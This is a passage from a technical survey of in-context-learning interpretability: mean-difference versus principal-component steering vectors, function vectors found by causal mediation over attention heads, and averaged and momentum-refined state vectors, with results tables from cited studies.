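Reversing the mean difference changed accuracy by 57 points on average, while reversing the principal component changed it by 13. The component had no net effect on refusal in either direction. Components of pooled states did about as badly when added, averaging 53%, compared with 75% for the mean difference. The mean difference also had a larger effect than either kind of component on all seven behaviors in open-ended answers rated by GPT-4.

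Part of this gap may come from how strongly each vector was applied. Im and Li gave every method the same range of multipliers, from 0.5 to 3, but scaled the components to length 1 and left the mean difference at its natural length. If that length was well above 1, the components were never applied as strongly as the mean difference. Wu and colleagues avoid this in their benchmark by scaling both to length 1 and then tuning the strength. In at least one case, the component also had the wrong direction. When Im and Li plotted the states for accepting correction, the positive and negative ones differed along a line almost at right angles to the component.

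On questions where the model already favored the right answer, adding the mean difference lowered that answer's probability by 34 points for refusal and 53 for survival instinct. The vector moves negative states to where positive ones are, so it pushes states that are already there too far.

### When a principal component can still help

The leading component has one property that the mean lacks. Without centring, it satisfies

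λw = Σᵢ (w · dᵢ) dᵢ

for some positive number λ. In other words, w is a weighted sum of the differences, and each difference counts in proportion to how far it points along w. A demonstration that has little to do with the others gets little weight.

Suppose that three pairs have a difference of (3, 0), and a fourth, badly chosen pair has a difference of (0, 2). The bad pair shifts the mean to (2.25, 0.5), but the first principal component is still (1, 0), the direction of the other three pairs. If the bad pair's difference is instead (0, 6), its squared length of 36 exceeds the other three pairs' total of 27. The component then changes to (0, 1), while the mean moves only to (2.25, 1.5). PCA therefore protects against small errors in unusual directions but is more vulnerable to large ones, and with only a handful of demonstrations, one large outlier is enough to change the component.

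Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024) give this kind of filtering as their reason for using PCA in *Reducing Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models via Latent Space Steering*. They paired accurate image captions with versions to which a GPT model had added false details, and took the leading component over 50 examples to remove whatever was specific to one image. They also added a second component, computed in the same way from the image encoder. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions about which objects an image contains rose from 79.8% to 86.5% in LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images.

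The filtering was far from complete. When *Revis* (2026) tested the same method, the share of captions with invented objects fell from 14% to 9%, but the score on a benchmark of general reasoning about images also fell, from 70.2 to 56.4. *Revis* argues that raw steering vectors remain mixed with the model's general expectations about language. If all 50 pairs contain the same unwanted difference, both PCA and the mean will keep it as part of the signal.

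The two methods perform similarly in direct comparisons on newer models. Xu and colleagues extracted principal-component and mean-difference vectors from truthful and false answers and tested them on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that some people answer incorrectly because of common misconceptions.

| Model and format | No vector | Mean difference | Principal component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, multiple choice | 55.1% | 60.1% | 59.2% |
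| Qwen2.5 1.5B, open answers | 27.2% | 30.1% | 28.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | 50.6% | 56.8% | 62.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, open answers | 43.5% | 45.9% | 45.3% |

The mean difference does better in three of the four comparisons, by small margins, and the principal component does better in the other by 6 points. So the component can be a useful vector, and the near-chance results of Im and Li do not hold in every setting. The mean difference is still the safer default because it has a natural sign and length and involves no hidden choice about centring.

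### Why style suits paired differences better than lookup

Both methods produce one fixed shift, so they suit tasks where the same change applies to every input, such as making a sentence polite. The prompt already contains the rude sentence and the model can already paraphrase, so the vector only has to change the tone.

Brumley and colleagues got large effects of this kind. In-context vectors raised the share of outputs that passed a safety classifier from 67% to 96% in Llama 2 7B, and the share of positive continuations of bad restaurant and shop reviews from 24% to 87% in the chat version. These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works. The vectors made the text much more repetitive, and Brumley and colleagues graded only outputs above a minimum level of variety. The safety classifier also passes any harmless text, whether or not it preserves the original meaning. Vectors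 from plain pairs of rude and polite sentences gave more fluent text but had a somewhat weaker effect.

The stereotype tests in *Dialz* have a similar weakness, since a model can easily avoid stereotypes by refusing to answer. GPT-4o rated how stereotypical Mistral 7B's answers were. Steering with a principal component from pairs of sentences about race cut the average rating from 7.1 to 2.2 out of 10, while an instruction to be fair cut it to 5.0. In the paper's example, however, the steered model declines to write the requested story.

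The step-by-step vector also changed how much the model reasoned, without adding mathematical knowledge. Answers became longer as α rose. Liu and colleagues generated answers to each problem at 20 strengths and took the most common one. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 56.0% on three mathematics and science benchmarks this way, compared with 52.6% when the vote was over the same number of answers generated without the vector.

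Naming a country's capital requires a different answer for each input. The difference between the representations of "Paris" and "France" includes a general change from country to city and information specific to that pair. Averaging the differences across pairs keeps the general part. Adding this average to the representation of "Egypt" may move the model toward cities, but the average lacks the information needed to identify Cairo.

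A fixed vector can trigger a lookup, as last-token vectors do, but those are taken at the arrow, where the model is about to output a capital. An in-context vector made from plain pairs is taken at the end of "Paris", where the capital has already appeared and the model is predicting what follows, so that state is unlikely to encode the instruction "name the capital".

Brumley and colleagues' capitalization results fit this explanation. Vectors extracted from plain pairs of a word and its capitalized form gave 25.9% accuracy, slightly below the 28.8% without any vector. Accuracy rose to 66.5% when both sides of each pair contained the question and only one side had the right answer. Even with such pairs, in-context vectors did worse than function vectors on capitals, antonyms, synonyms and capitalization. Brumley and colleagues suggest that one direction in the whole hidden state is unlikely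 to isolate the mechanism for such a precise task.

Vector arithmetic might hold along a few directions of the hidden state. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) split the hidden states of six models on antonym prompts into principal components. Along a few components, mostly in later layers, a regression predicted the answer's coordinate well from the coordinates of the query and the separator token. This is close to vector arithmetic, but the query supplies part of the sum, and the arithmetic works only in a small part of the space. There is no particular reason to expect the leading component of the full differences to lie in that part.

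Kwon and colleagues fit a linear map by minimizing the same kind of squared error. They found that a constant vector could not capture how the effect of demonstrations varies from query to query, so even the mean difference, which is the best constant vector, may not be good enough for lookups.

### Using the method for classification

In classification, neither the query nor the answer is a better version of the other. Li and colleagues, in their work on implicit in-context learning, included in-context vectors in their comparison by treating the query text as the negative example and its answer as the positive one. For a news story about a football match, the story is the negative text and the word "Sports" is the positive text.

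Classification demonstrations fit the method's paired format, but their differences don't capture the whole task. Li and colleagues used five demonstrations per class for most tasks, so the answers include every label equally often. The differences therefore share the change from a long text to a short label. Adding that shift could encourage the model to reply with a label, but it gives little help in choosing between "Sports" and "Business".

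The strengths that Li and colleagues chose support this reading. They searched by hand for the best α on each of nine tasks in Llama 2 7B, and chose 0.02 for six of them. For news topics the best value was 0.0001, the smallest they tried, and accuracy was 72.4%, barely above the 70.2% without a vector. Average accuracy over all nine tasks rose from 58.1% to 64.4%, slightly less than with a last-token vector.

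## Selecting attention heads by their causal effect

A function vector uses only a few attention heads, so it excludes some of the irrelevant information in a whole hidden state. Todd and colleagues leave out the MLPs because only attention can move information about the demonstrations to the last token.

Researchers find the heads by causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of an effect passes through a particular intermediate step. For example, exercise lowers blood pressure partly by reducing weight. To measure that part, one would have to give people who do not exercise the weight they would have if they did, change nothing else, and see how far their blood pressure fell. This is impossible with people but easy with a language model, because researchers can overwrite one component's output and let the rest of the model run as usual. In this case, the cause is a set of correct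 demonstrations, the intermediate step is one attention head's output, and the outcome is the probability of the right answer.

### From head scores to a function vector

The procedure has six steps. As before, a_(l,j) is the output of head j in layer l at the last token, and f(p)[y] is the probability the model gives to answer y after prompt p.

1. For each task t, collect a set P_t of 100 ten-shot prompts that the model answers correctly, and average each head's output over them: ā^t_(l,j) = (1/|P_t|) Σ_p a_(l,j)(p).
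2. Write 25 more ten-shot prompts and shuffle their outputs, so that the demonstrations no longer show the task. A shortened example is "hot → night, up → cold, day → down, dark →".
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt p̃ and record the probability of the correct answer y. Run it again with one head's output replaced by its mean from step 1. The rise in probability is the head's causal indirect effect: CIE = f(p̃ | a_(l,j) := ā^t_(l,j))[y] − f(p̃)[y].
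4. Repeat this for every head and every shuffled prompt. Average each head's effects over the prompts of a task and then over all tasks, which gives its average indirect effect, or AIE.
5. Take the heads with the highest AIE as the set A, and sum their mean outputs for the task. This sum is the function vector: v_t = Σ_A ā^t_(l,j).
6. Add v_t to the last token's hidden state about a third of the way through the network, which is layer 9 in GPT-J.

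Suppose the model gives "light" a probability of 0.10 after the shuffled prompt, and 0.25 when one head's output is replaced with its mean output over correct antonym prompts. The head's effect on this prompt is 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15. If its effect on a second prompt is 0.05, its average indirect effect (AIE) over the two is 0.10. Real AIEs are smaller, at about 0.053 for the strongest head in GPT-J and 0.037 for the strongest in Llama 2 70B.

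The shuffled prompts contain the same words in the same format as correct ones, and their outputs still show what kind of answer to give. A head therefore scores high only if it restores the link between inputs and outputs, which the shuffling destroyed. A head that carried only "answer with a city" would probably score close to zero on the capitals task. Taking a mean in step 3 also helps, because an average over 100 prompts with different queries is unlikely to contain the answer to any one of them.

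The set A is the same for every task, and only the heads' mean outputs change. Todd and colleagues justify this by noting that largely the same heads score highest on each task. Most of these heads are in or slightly before the middle layers and attend mainly to the outputs of the demonstrations.

### The cost of the search

With 25 shuffled prompts, testing GPT-J's 28 × 16 = 448 heads takes 448 × 25 = 11,200 patched passes per task. Todd and colleagues used 18 tasks, for a total of 201,600 passes, each over a ten-shot prompt. Llama 2 70B has 5,120 heads, so the same 25 prompts would take 128,000 passes per task through a much larger model.

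All tasks share the set A, so this search is necessary only once per model. A new task then requires only the 100 ordinary passes of step 1.

The number of heads in A is a judgment call. In GPT-J, accuracy on most tasks improved little beyond ten heads, though a few tasks continued to benefit from more. For other models, Todd and colleagues scaled the number roughly with the model's total, using 20 heads for Llama 2 7B, 50 for Llama 2 13B and GPT-NeoX (an open model with 20 billion parameters), and 100 for Llama 2 70B, or about 2–3% of each model's heads.

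### How much accuracy function vectors add

The main test covers six tasks: antonyms, capitalization, country capitals, English-to-French translation, past tenses and plurals. Todd and colleagues added the vector either to a query with no demonstrations or to a query that followed ten shuffled demonstrations.

| Model | Query alone | Query alone, with vector | Shuffled demonstrations | Shuffled demonstrations, with vector |
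|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These percentages count only queries that the model answers correctly with ten proper demonstrations, so ordinary few-shot prompting would score 100% by definition. If a model answers 80 of 100 queries correctly with demonstrations, and the vector recovers 46 of those 80, the reported figure is 57.5% rather than 46%. When Todd and colleagues included every query for GPT-J, however, accuracy fell only slightly on a few tasks and hardly changed on the rest.

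The vector greatly raises accuracy on the query alone in both GPT-J and Llama 2 70B, to far above the 9.5% that GPT-J reached with averaged hidden states at the same layer. The gain varies widely by task. With the vector, GPT-J reached 83% on capitals and 20% on past tenses. Across 34 additional tasks, average accuracy on the query alone was 46% in GPT-J and 74% in Llama 2 70B. The vector had little effect in GPT-J on synonyms, sentiment, changing capitals to lower case, or naming an athlete's sport.

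Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, repeated the extraction in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, taking the top 2% of heads in each. Adding the vectors to prompts with shuffled labels restored most of the few-shot accuracy in most of the models, but not in Pythia 2.8B. The method therefore works in models other than GPT-J, though all 12 models tested date from 2023 or earlier.

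### What the vector contains

If the capitals vector is treated as a final hidden state, the most likely words are "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris". A function vector might therefore work only by making words of the right kind more likely. To test this, Todd and colleagues trained new vectors to match each original vector's probabilities over its top 100 words. On the antonym task, the new vector reached 4.8% accuracy, compared with 48.2% for the original. Vectors trained to match probabilities over the whole vocabulary did much better on some tasks, but they were still less accurate than the originals on all six.

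The words that become more likely after injection also depend on the query. When the query was "South Africa", the capitals vector raised the log-probability of "Pret", the first part of "Pretoria", by 4.7, and that of "London" by only 1.3. The vector is the same for every country, so the model must look up the capital in the layers after the injection.

Antonyms support the same conclusion. If the vector v moved the representation of one word directly to that of its opposite, then big + v = small and small + v = big. Substituting the first equation into the second gives 2v = 0, so v would have to be zero. A fixed vector can work in both directions if it instead signals the model to "give the opposite".

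Function vectors can also be combined by arithmetic, though not reliably. One composite task is to name the capital of the last country in a list. Todd and colleagues built a vector for it without demonstrations of that task:

v(capital of last) = v(copy last) + v(capital of first) − v(copy first)

In GPT-J, this sum reached 60% accuracy, compared with 32% for ten demonstrations of the composite task. The same method failed for translating the last word of a list, and in Llama 2 13B the summed vector for capitals did much worse than one extracted in the usual way.

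### The objection that heads interact

Step 3 restores one head at a time, so it cannot measure the combined effect of several heads. The invented probabilities below show two ways this can mislead.

| Pair of heads | Neither restored | First only | Second only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complementary | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Redundant | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The complementary heads each score zero, so the search discards both, although together they would add 0.50. The redundant heads each score 0.30, so the search may keep both, but the second adds nothing once the first is included.

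The score accounts for some interactions between heads, including cases where one head works through another. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) describes a clear example in GPT-2 small, where the model has to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". One group of heads copies a name to the end of the sentence, and four earlier heads reduce that group's attention to the repeated name, "John". If step 3 restored one of those earlier heads, the later heads would respond to the change, and the score would include the result. However, the score does not capture how one head's effect depends on whether another has also been restored.

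There may be no correct way to divide credit among the heads. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) analyzes a toy attention model with three heads, where making the best possible predictions requires only that the heads' contributions add up to a particular sum. If the sum has to be 6, then 6 + 0 + 0 and 2 + 2 + 2 give exactly the same predictions, but removing the first head removes the whole sum in the first case and a third of it in the second. A head's score can therefore depend on how training happened to divide the sum among the heads.

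Todd and colleagues test the selected heads together, since the function vector is the sum of their outputs. A poor selection would result in low accuracy, so the results in GPT-J and Llama 2 70B show that the chosen heads are good enough to trigger many tasks. Another set might still work as well or better.

Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, found such alternative sets with a method that needs much less computation. From ordinary text, they estimate what each head typically adds at a given token, such as the colon in "hot: cold". They then average the head's output at the final colon of a task's few-shot prompts, subtract the typical output, and select the ten heads with the longest difference vectors. After the initial estimates are made, this takes one pass per prompt, with no shuffled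 prompts or patching.

They compared the two ways of choosing heads in Gemma 2 2B. For each set of heads, they injected either the plain sum of the mean outputs, as Todd and colleagues do, or the sum of the differences from typical output. The table shows accuracy on queries without demonstrations.

| Task | Causal heads, plain sum | Causal heads, differences | Deviating heads, plain sum | Deviating heads, differences |
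|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 57% | 82% | 79% | 76% |
| Capitals | 91% | 91% | 1% | 1% |
| Past tenses | 47% | 87% | 96% | 93% |
| Country to language | 27% | 40% | 40% | 37% |
| Country to currency | 7% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| English to French | 0% | 10% | 38% | 26% |

The two selections shared only two or three of their ten heads. The causal heads were in layers 12–15, and the deviating heads were in layers 6–9. Both sets still produced antonyms and past tenses well, so a high causal score does not mean that a head is indispensable. Selecting by deviation takes less compute but is risky, because the deviating heads failed almost completely on capitals and currencies. In GPT-J, the two methods had four to seven heads in common and gave equal accuracy.

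The choice of baseline mattered as much as the choice of heads. For the causal heads, subtracting the typical output raised average accuracy from 38% to 58%, with gains on five tasks and no difference on the sixth. This resembles the gain from centring averaged hidden states, and suggests that head outputs also contain a generic part that lowers accuracy. Subtraction never helped for the deviating heads. However, Adler and colleagues used one injection layer and one strength for all four combinations, which may have suited some of them better than others.

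A different response to the objection is to fit all the heads together. Saglam, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, object that a function vector gives the chosen heads equal weight and the rest none. They keep the mean outputs but multiply each by a trained weight ω, and add a separate vector at every layer:

v_l = Σ_j ω_(l,j) ā_(l,j)

For GPT-J, gradient descent adjusts all 448 weights at once to raise the probability of correct answers on shuffled prompts. Because every head is active during training, the weights can reflect pairs of heads that complement or duplicate each other. However, each task needs its own training run, whereas Todd and colleagues use the same set of heads for every task.

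Neither a causal score nor a trained weight explains what a head contributes. When Adler and colleagues injected a vector for capitals into GPT-2 small, the model named a capital city for all 120 queries, but almost never the right one. The vector made the model answer with a capital but did not supply the rule for choosing which one.

Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, score each head separately on these two roles, much as Horiba and colleagues split whole task vectors. For classification, a head's recognition score is the length of its output's projection onto the space spanned by the permitted labels' unembedding vectors. To get the learning score, they take the dot product of the head's output with Horiba and colleagues' mapping direction, which points toward the correct label and away from the others, and divide it by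 the recognition score.

Both scores take little compute and are easier to interpret than a change in probability, but they measure only a head's direct contribution to the labels. A head that affects the labels through later layers could score low on both. Function vectors appear to work this way, since they have almost no effect when added near the end of the network.

### Function-vector heads and induction heads

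Before the work on function vectors, induction heads were the leading explanation of in-context learning. When a token repeats, an induction head attends to whatever followed it the first time, so if a text mentions "Marta Novak" and later "Marta", the head raises the probability of "Novak". The heads that Todd and colleagues selected look similar in few-shot prompts because they attend to the outputs that followed earlier separators. But only three of the ten heads selected in GPT-J also behaved like induction heads on random repeated tokens.

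Yin and Steinhardt compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models. They ranked every head by its causal effect, as in the procedure above, and separately by how strongly it attends to the induction target in repeated random sequences. The top 2% of the two rankings had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. The scores are nonetheless correlated. In most models, the top function-vector heads are at about the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction heads are at about the same percentiles for causal effect.

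This correlation complicates any attempt to find out which type matters more. When Yin and Steinhardt disabled the top heads of each type by replacing their outputs with an average over all tasks, few-shot accuracy fell in both cases, though more for function-vector heads. Some of the disabled induction heads also had high function-vector scores, so the researchers ran the test again and spared any head in the top 2% of the other ranking. The results then separated:

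- Disabling induction heads did about as little damage as disabling random heads, in models with more than a billion parameters.
- Disabling function-vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially, and the difference between the two types grew with model size.
- In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two types mattered about equally.

The test somewhat favors function-vector heads because they are defined by a score that already measures how much they help with few-shot answers. Yin and Steinhardt computed the scores on 26 tasks and measured accuracy on 19 others, which rules out the particular scoring tasks as the source of the heads' importance but does not remove this bias.

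Earlier studies reached the opposite conclusion partly because they defined in-context learning as the improvement in a model's predictions between the 50th and 500th token of ordinary text. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models grew. Copying repeated names and phrases, as induction heads do, probably helps a great deal in predicting long documents but very little in a task such as producing antonyms.

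Seven of the models are Pythia models with saved checkpoints, so Yin and Steinhardt could also follow individual heads through training. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the eventual function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which declined as their causal effects grew. No head changed from a function-vector head to an induction head. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction helps models develop the more abstract function-vector mechanism. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when induction heads appeared, long before function-vector heads appeared, which fits the idea that copying contributes at first. But some function-vector heads never had a high induction score, so they cannot all have developed from induction heads.

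Yang, Cho and Inoue propose an explanation for the correlation based on newer models, mainly Llama 3 8B. On average, the top 10% of induction heads ranked in about the top 20% for recognition but only in the top 50% for learning the mapping. Copying earlier labels gives the model the set of possible labels but doesn't help it much in choosing between them.

### Function vectors for visual relations

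*Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (Fu, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to models that take images as well as text. The task is to name the object that has a certain relation to another. Given a picture and the word "lamp", for example, the model might have to name the object above the lamp. Four demonstrations, each with its own picture, show which relation to use. In the comparison prompts for step 3, each of the four answers follows a different relation, so the model cannot infer a single rule.

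Fu and colleagues tested OpenFlamingo 4B and the newer Qwen3-VL 4B. As in text models, a few heads in the intermediate layers accounted for most of the causal effect. They chose a separate set of ten heads for each relation, while Todd and colleagues used one set for all tasks. Accuracy peaked with 6–12 heads and declined as more were added, which Fu and colleagues attribute to noise from less relevant heads.

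They then trained each extracted function vector further with gradient descent, keeping the model's weights fixed, to raise the probability of the right answer on 1,000 synthetic pictures presented without demonstrations. The table shows accuracy on pictures of ten objects that had not appeared in training.

| Model | Four demonstrations | Extracted vector | Trained vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo 4B | 9.4% | 11.0% | 13.6% |
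| Qwen3-VL 4B | 21.3% | 23.3% | 72.2% |

Training improved the vectors in both models, but the gain was large only in Qwen3-VL. Each picture contained the object named in the query and five others, so a model that picked one of the five at random would be right 20% of the time. In Qwen3-VL, the extracted vector and the four demonstrations were both barely better than guessing. OpenFlamingo stayed below the level of guessing even after training.

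The 72.2% is therefore good evidence that a single vector can make Qwen3-VL apply a spatial relation to unfamiliar objects. It is much weaker evidence that the ten heads encoded the relation before training, because training could change every entry of the vector. The comparison with few-shot prompting is also uneven, since the vector was trained on 1,000 labeled pictures and the prompt had only four. Fu and colleagues report that trained vectors also outperformed prompts with four demonstrations on real photographs, for both spatial relations and others such as "carrying" and "riding".

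In a last experiment, they combined the vectors for "above", "below", "left of" and "right of" to handle diagonal relations. To set the weights, they ran the model on one solved example with each vector separately, recorded the probability of the correct answer, and divided each probability by the sum of all four. If "above" gives 0.30, "right of" gives 0.20 and the other two give 0, the mixture is 0.6 × v(above) + 0.4 × v(right of). On 1,000 new problems, Qwen3-VL reached 45.1% accuracy with such mixtures and 28.7% with four demonstrations. OpenFlamingo reached 16.8% and 8.1%, respectively.

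## Refining a vector across successive demonstrations

A ten-shot prompt with a dummy query contains eleven separator tokens, each following one more complete demonstration than the one before. A last-token vector uses only the eleventh. In their work on state vectors, Li and colleagues combine vectors from several of the later separators, which takes almost no extra computation because one pass through the prompt produces them all.

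Let a_l be the combined output of all the attention heads in layer l at one separator. The state vector joins these outputs end to end over the first L layers:

V_i = [a_1, a_2, …, a_L]

The subscript i counts the complete demonstrations before the separator, so V_10 comes from the arrow after the dummy query. In Llama 2 7B, where accuracy peaked at around L = 14, the vector has 14 × 4,096 = 57,344 entries. Li and colleagues inject the vector by running the model on a new query and replacing the last arrow's attention output in each of the first L layers with the stored one. The MLPs and all layers after L run as usual.

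### Why the unrefined vector is a last-token vector

Without refinement, inserting the stored attention outputs a_1 through a_L at the arrow has exactly the same effect as overwriting the arrow's hidden state after layer L. Each layer adds its attention output a_l and MLP output m_l to the previous state h_(l−1), and m_l depends only on h_(l−1) and a_l. The runs with and without demonstrations start from the same embedding of the arrow, so inserting the stored a_1 makes m_1, and therefore h_1, match the run with demonstrations. The same argument applies to each later layer up to L. Li and colleagues therefore report one set of results for both methods.

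The argument holds only if both prompts use the same separator, whereas overwriting the hidden state works with any placeholder. The argument also requires that a token's embedding not depend on its position, which is true of GPT-J and Llama 2 because they handle position inside the attention heads.

The equivalence no longer holds when several state vectors are averaged. MLPs are not linear, so averaging state vectors is a different method from averaging hidden states. Suppose an MLP leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If the hidden state starts at 0, attention outputs of 2 and −2 give final states of 2 + 2 = 4 and −2 + 0 = −2, which average to 1. If the attention outputs are averaged first, the result is 0, the MLP also outputs 0, and the final state is 0.

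### Inner and momentum optimization

Li and colleagues call their first refinement inner optimization. It is a plain average, inspired by "model soups", in which researchers average the weights of several fine-tuned models. The general formula averages over all N demonstrations, but in the experiments they use only the last seven separators, because the early ones have seen too few demonstrations to work well. With ten demonstrations this gives

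V̄ = (V_4 + V_5 + … + V_10) / 7

Each of the seven arrows follows a different input, so the demonstrations' own inputs serve as extra dummy queries. Averaging across the arrows weakens the trace of each individual input.

The second refinement, momentum optimization, starts from the change between neighboring separators:

E_i = V_i − V_(i−1)

Li and colleagues treat this as the influence of demonstration i, "akin to the gradient". They feed the changes into a momentum algorithm and add the result to the average. The paper writes this step only as "opt", but gives 0.5 as the share of past momentum that the algorithm retains. In the textbook version, with a step size of 1, the running total is

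m_i = 0.5 m_(i−1) + E_i

and the refined vector is V̂ = V̄ + m_10. Recent changes count most, and each older one counts half as much as the one after it.

Here is a small case with three separators. The first entry of each vector is the task part, which grows with every demonstration, and the second is a trace of the current query:

V_1 = (2, −2), V_2 = (4, 3), V_3 = (6, 2)

The changes are E_2 = (2, 5) and E_3 = (2, −1). The running total starts at m_2 = (2, 5) and ends at m_3 = 0.5 × (2, 5) + (2, −1) = (3, 1.5).

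| Vector | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unrefined | V_3 | (6, 2) |
| Averaged | (V_1 + V_2 + V_3) / 3 | (4, 1) |
| With momentum | (4, 1) + (3, 1.5) | (7, 2.5) |

Averaging the vectors from successive arrow tokens halves the query-specific component, but it also shrinks the task component by a third, because the earlier tokens come after fewer demonstrations. Adding momentum makes the task component larger than it was before averaging, but it also brings back the query-specific component.

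Multiplying out the running total in the example gives m_3 = V_3 − (½V_2 + ½V_1). With seven separators, the total is V_10 minus a weighted average of the six earlier vectors, with weights of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on that sum to 1. Anything common to all the separators cancels, leaving the direction in which the vector has been moving. Momentum optimization is thus an extrapolation, roughly an estimate of what a few more demonstrations would have done.

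There is some evidence that state vectors follow a trend that could be extrapolated. Li and colleagues plotted the vectors on their first two principal components and found that vectors from the same position in the prompt clustered together. The first position was separate from the rest, and the clusters shifted steadily as the position increased. The same pattern appeared in GPT-J.

### What the refinements gain

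The main experiment used ten demonstrations and six tasks: antonyms, English-to-French translation, and naming a musician's instrument, a person's occupation, a product's company and a landmark's country. The state vectors were injected into prompts that contained only the query. The second and fourth columns of results add six tasks, most of them easier.

| Method | Llama 2 7B, six tasks | Llama 2 7B, all twelve | GPT-J, six tasks | GPT-J, all twelve |
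|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query alone | 0.3% | 0.2% | 3.0% | 5.2% |
| Unrefined | 53.7% | 69.4% | 35.6% | 41.4% |
| Averaged | 63.9% | 76.0% | 41.5% | 47.8% |
| With momentum | 65.2% | 76.3% | 43.9% | 49.7% |
| Few-shot prompt | 72.5% | 83.1% | 55.8% | 73.1% |

Most of the improvement comes from averaging. It closes over half of the performance gap between the unrefined vector and the few-shot prompt in Llama 2 7B on the six main tasks, but only about a fifth in GPT-J on all twelve. Momentum adds little, and its effect is inconsistent. In Llama 2 7B, it gained 6.8 points on companies, lost 3.3 on countries, and slightly lowered the average over the six additional tasks. In GPT-J, it raised the six-task average by 2.4 points, mostly because of a 12.4-point gain on occupations.

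Much of the benefit of averaging seems to come from avoiding very bad vectors. Li and colleagues repeated every experiment with five random seeds, each with its own demonstrations and dummy query. On the landmark task in Llama 2 7B, the unrefined vector had a mean accuracy of 57.8% with a standard deviation of 26.3 points, so some seeds must have failed badly. Averaging raised the mean to 81.0% and cut the deviation to 1.7. Across the six main tasks, the mean deviation fell from 12.7 points to 3.7 with averaging and 2.6 with momentum. In GPT-J, it fell from 8.4 to 3.3 with averaging and 1.7 with momentum. On news classification in Llama 2 7B, however, the deviation rose from 1.3 to 5.5 with averaging and 8.3 with momentum.

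A separate test on three tasks varied either the demonstrations or the dummy query 100 times. The dummy query mattered more, and averaging reduced the sensitivity to both. This fits the idea that averaging mainly removes traces of individual queries.

The low spread with momentum is harder to explain. If the traces at the seven separators were independent and equally large, averaging would reduce the variance to a seventh of the unrefined vector's, but textbook momentum would raise it to about one and a half times the unrefined vector's. Either the traces left after averaging rarely change an answer, or the experiments used a gentler momentum step than the textbook one.

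The refinements also helped in larger models. In the published version of the paper, Li and colleagues report that Llama 2 70B's accuracy on three tasks rose from 58.5% to 62.9% with averaging and 65.5% with momentum, compared with 76.9% for the few-shot prompt. They also injected the vectors with the ten demonstrations still in the prompt, which raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy on the six main tasks from 72.5% to 73.0% with averaging and 73.8% with momentum. On some tasks, the averaged vector did slightly worse than the demonstrations alone, which Li and colleagues attribute to traces of the other inputs.

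The large gain from averaging did not carry over to text classification. Kwon and colleagues ran the official code, with averaging but no momentum, on their eight datasets with 30 demonstrations. The averaged state vector beat the last-token vector by a mean of 2.4 points in Llama 2 7B, but by less than a point in Llama 2 13B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, and it was 0.4 points worse in Llama 3.1 8B. One likely reason is that the last-token vector was already more stable on these datasets. Its standard deviation was below 8 points on every dataset in every model, compared with 26 points on landmarks. The effect of averaging also varied widely between datasets. In Llama 2 7B, the state vector gained 11.7 points on encyclopedia entries and lost 7.2 on hate speech.

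Dong and colleagues keep the vectors from several separators separate instead of averaging them, and overwrite each arrow in a new few-shot prompt with the vector from the same position. In Llama 13B and Pythia 12B, this was consistently more accurate than overwriting only the last arrow, but it requires demonstrations in the prompt, since a query on its own has only one arrow. For up to 100 demonstrations, Li and colleagues extract a state vector from each group of ten and combine the groups.

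### The analogy with gradient descent

The names of the two refinements come from a theory of in-context learning. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, repeatedly changes the weights in whichever direction reduces a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. For a linear layer y = Wx, the change from one step over several training examples is

ΔW = Σ_i e_i ⊗ x_i

where x_i is an input, e_i is the error signal for its output (the gradient of the loss times the negative learning rate), and ⊗ turns two vectors into a matrix.

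An attention head has a similar form if one removes the softmax, the step that turns its raw scores into positive weights that sum to 1. Let x′_i be the hidden states of the demonstration tokens, q the vector with which the arrow searches the earlier tokens, and W_K and W_V the matrices that produce the tokens' keys and values. The output is then

a ≈ (W_0 + Σ_i (W_V x′_i) ⊗ (W_K x′_i)) q

Here W_0 depends only on the query's tokens. The sum matches ΔW if W_K x′_i is treated as a training input and W_V x′_i as an error signal. *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (2022) applied this correspondence to language models, and Li and colleagues infer from it that the attention output can be seen as parameters trained on the demonstrations.

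Some transformers do behave this way. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) trained a single attention layer without softmax on linear regression problems, and it performed identically to one step of gradient descent. But that experiment had a definite loss and a model built to fit the theory. For language models, *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) objects that real attention uses softmax and the analogy doesn't specify the loss function or the training data.

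The missing loss is the more serious problem. An error signal compares a prediction with a correct answer, whereas W_V x′_i is a transformed hidden state, and the correspondence gives no reason to think that it measures an error. Neither refinement minimizes a loss. Both combine vectors from one forward pass using fixed weights, without checking whether the new vector makes correct answers more likely. Correct answers are needed only to choose L on a development set.

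Even with softmax removed, E_i is not a change in weights. The state vector stores the head's output, which is a matrix times q, and both factors change from one arrow to the next. If W_i is the whole matrix at arrow i, then

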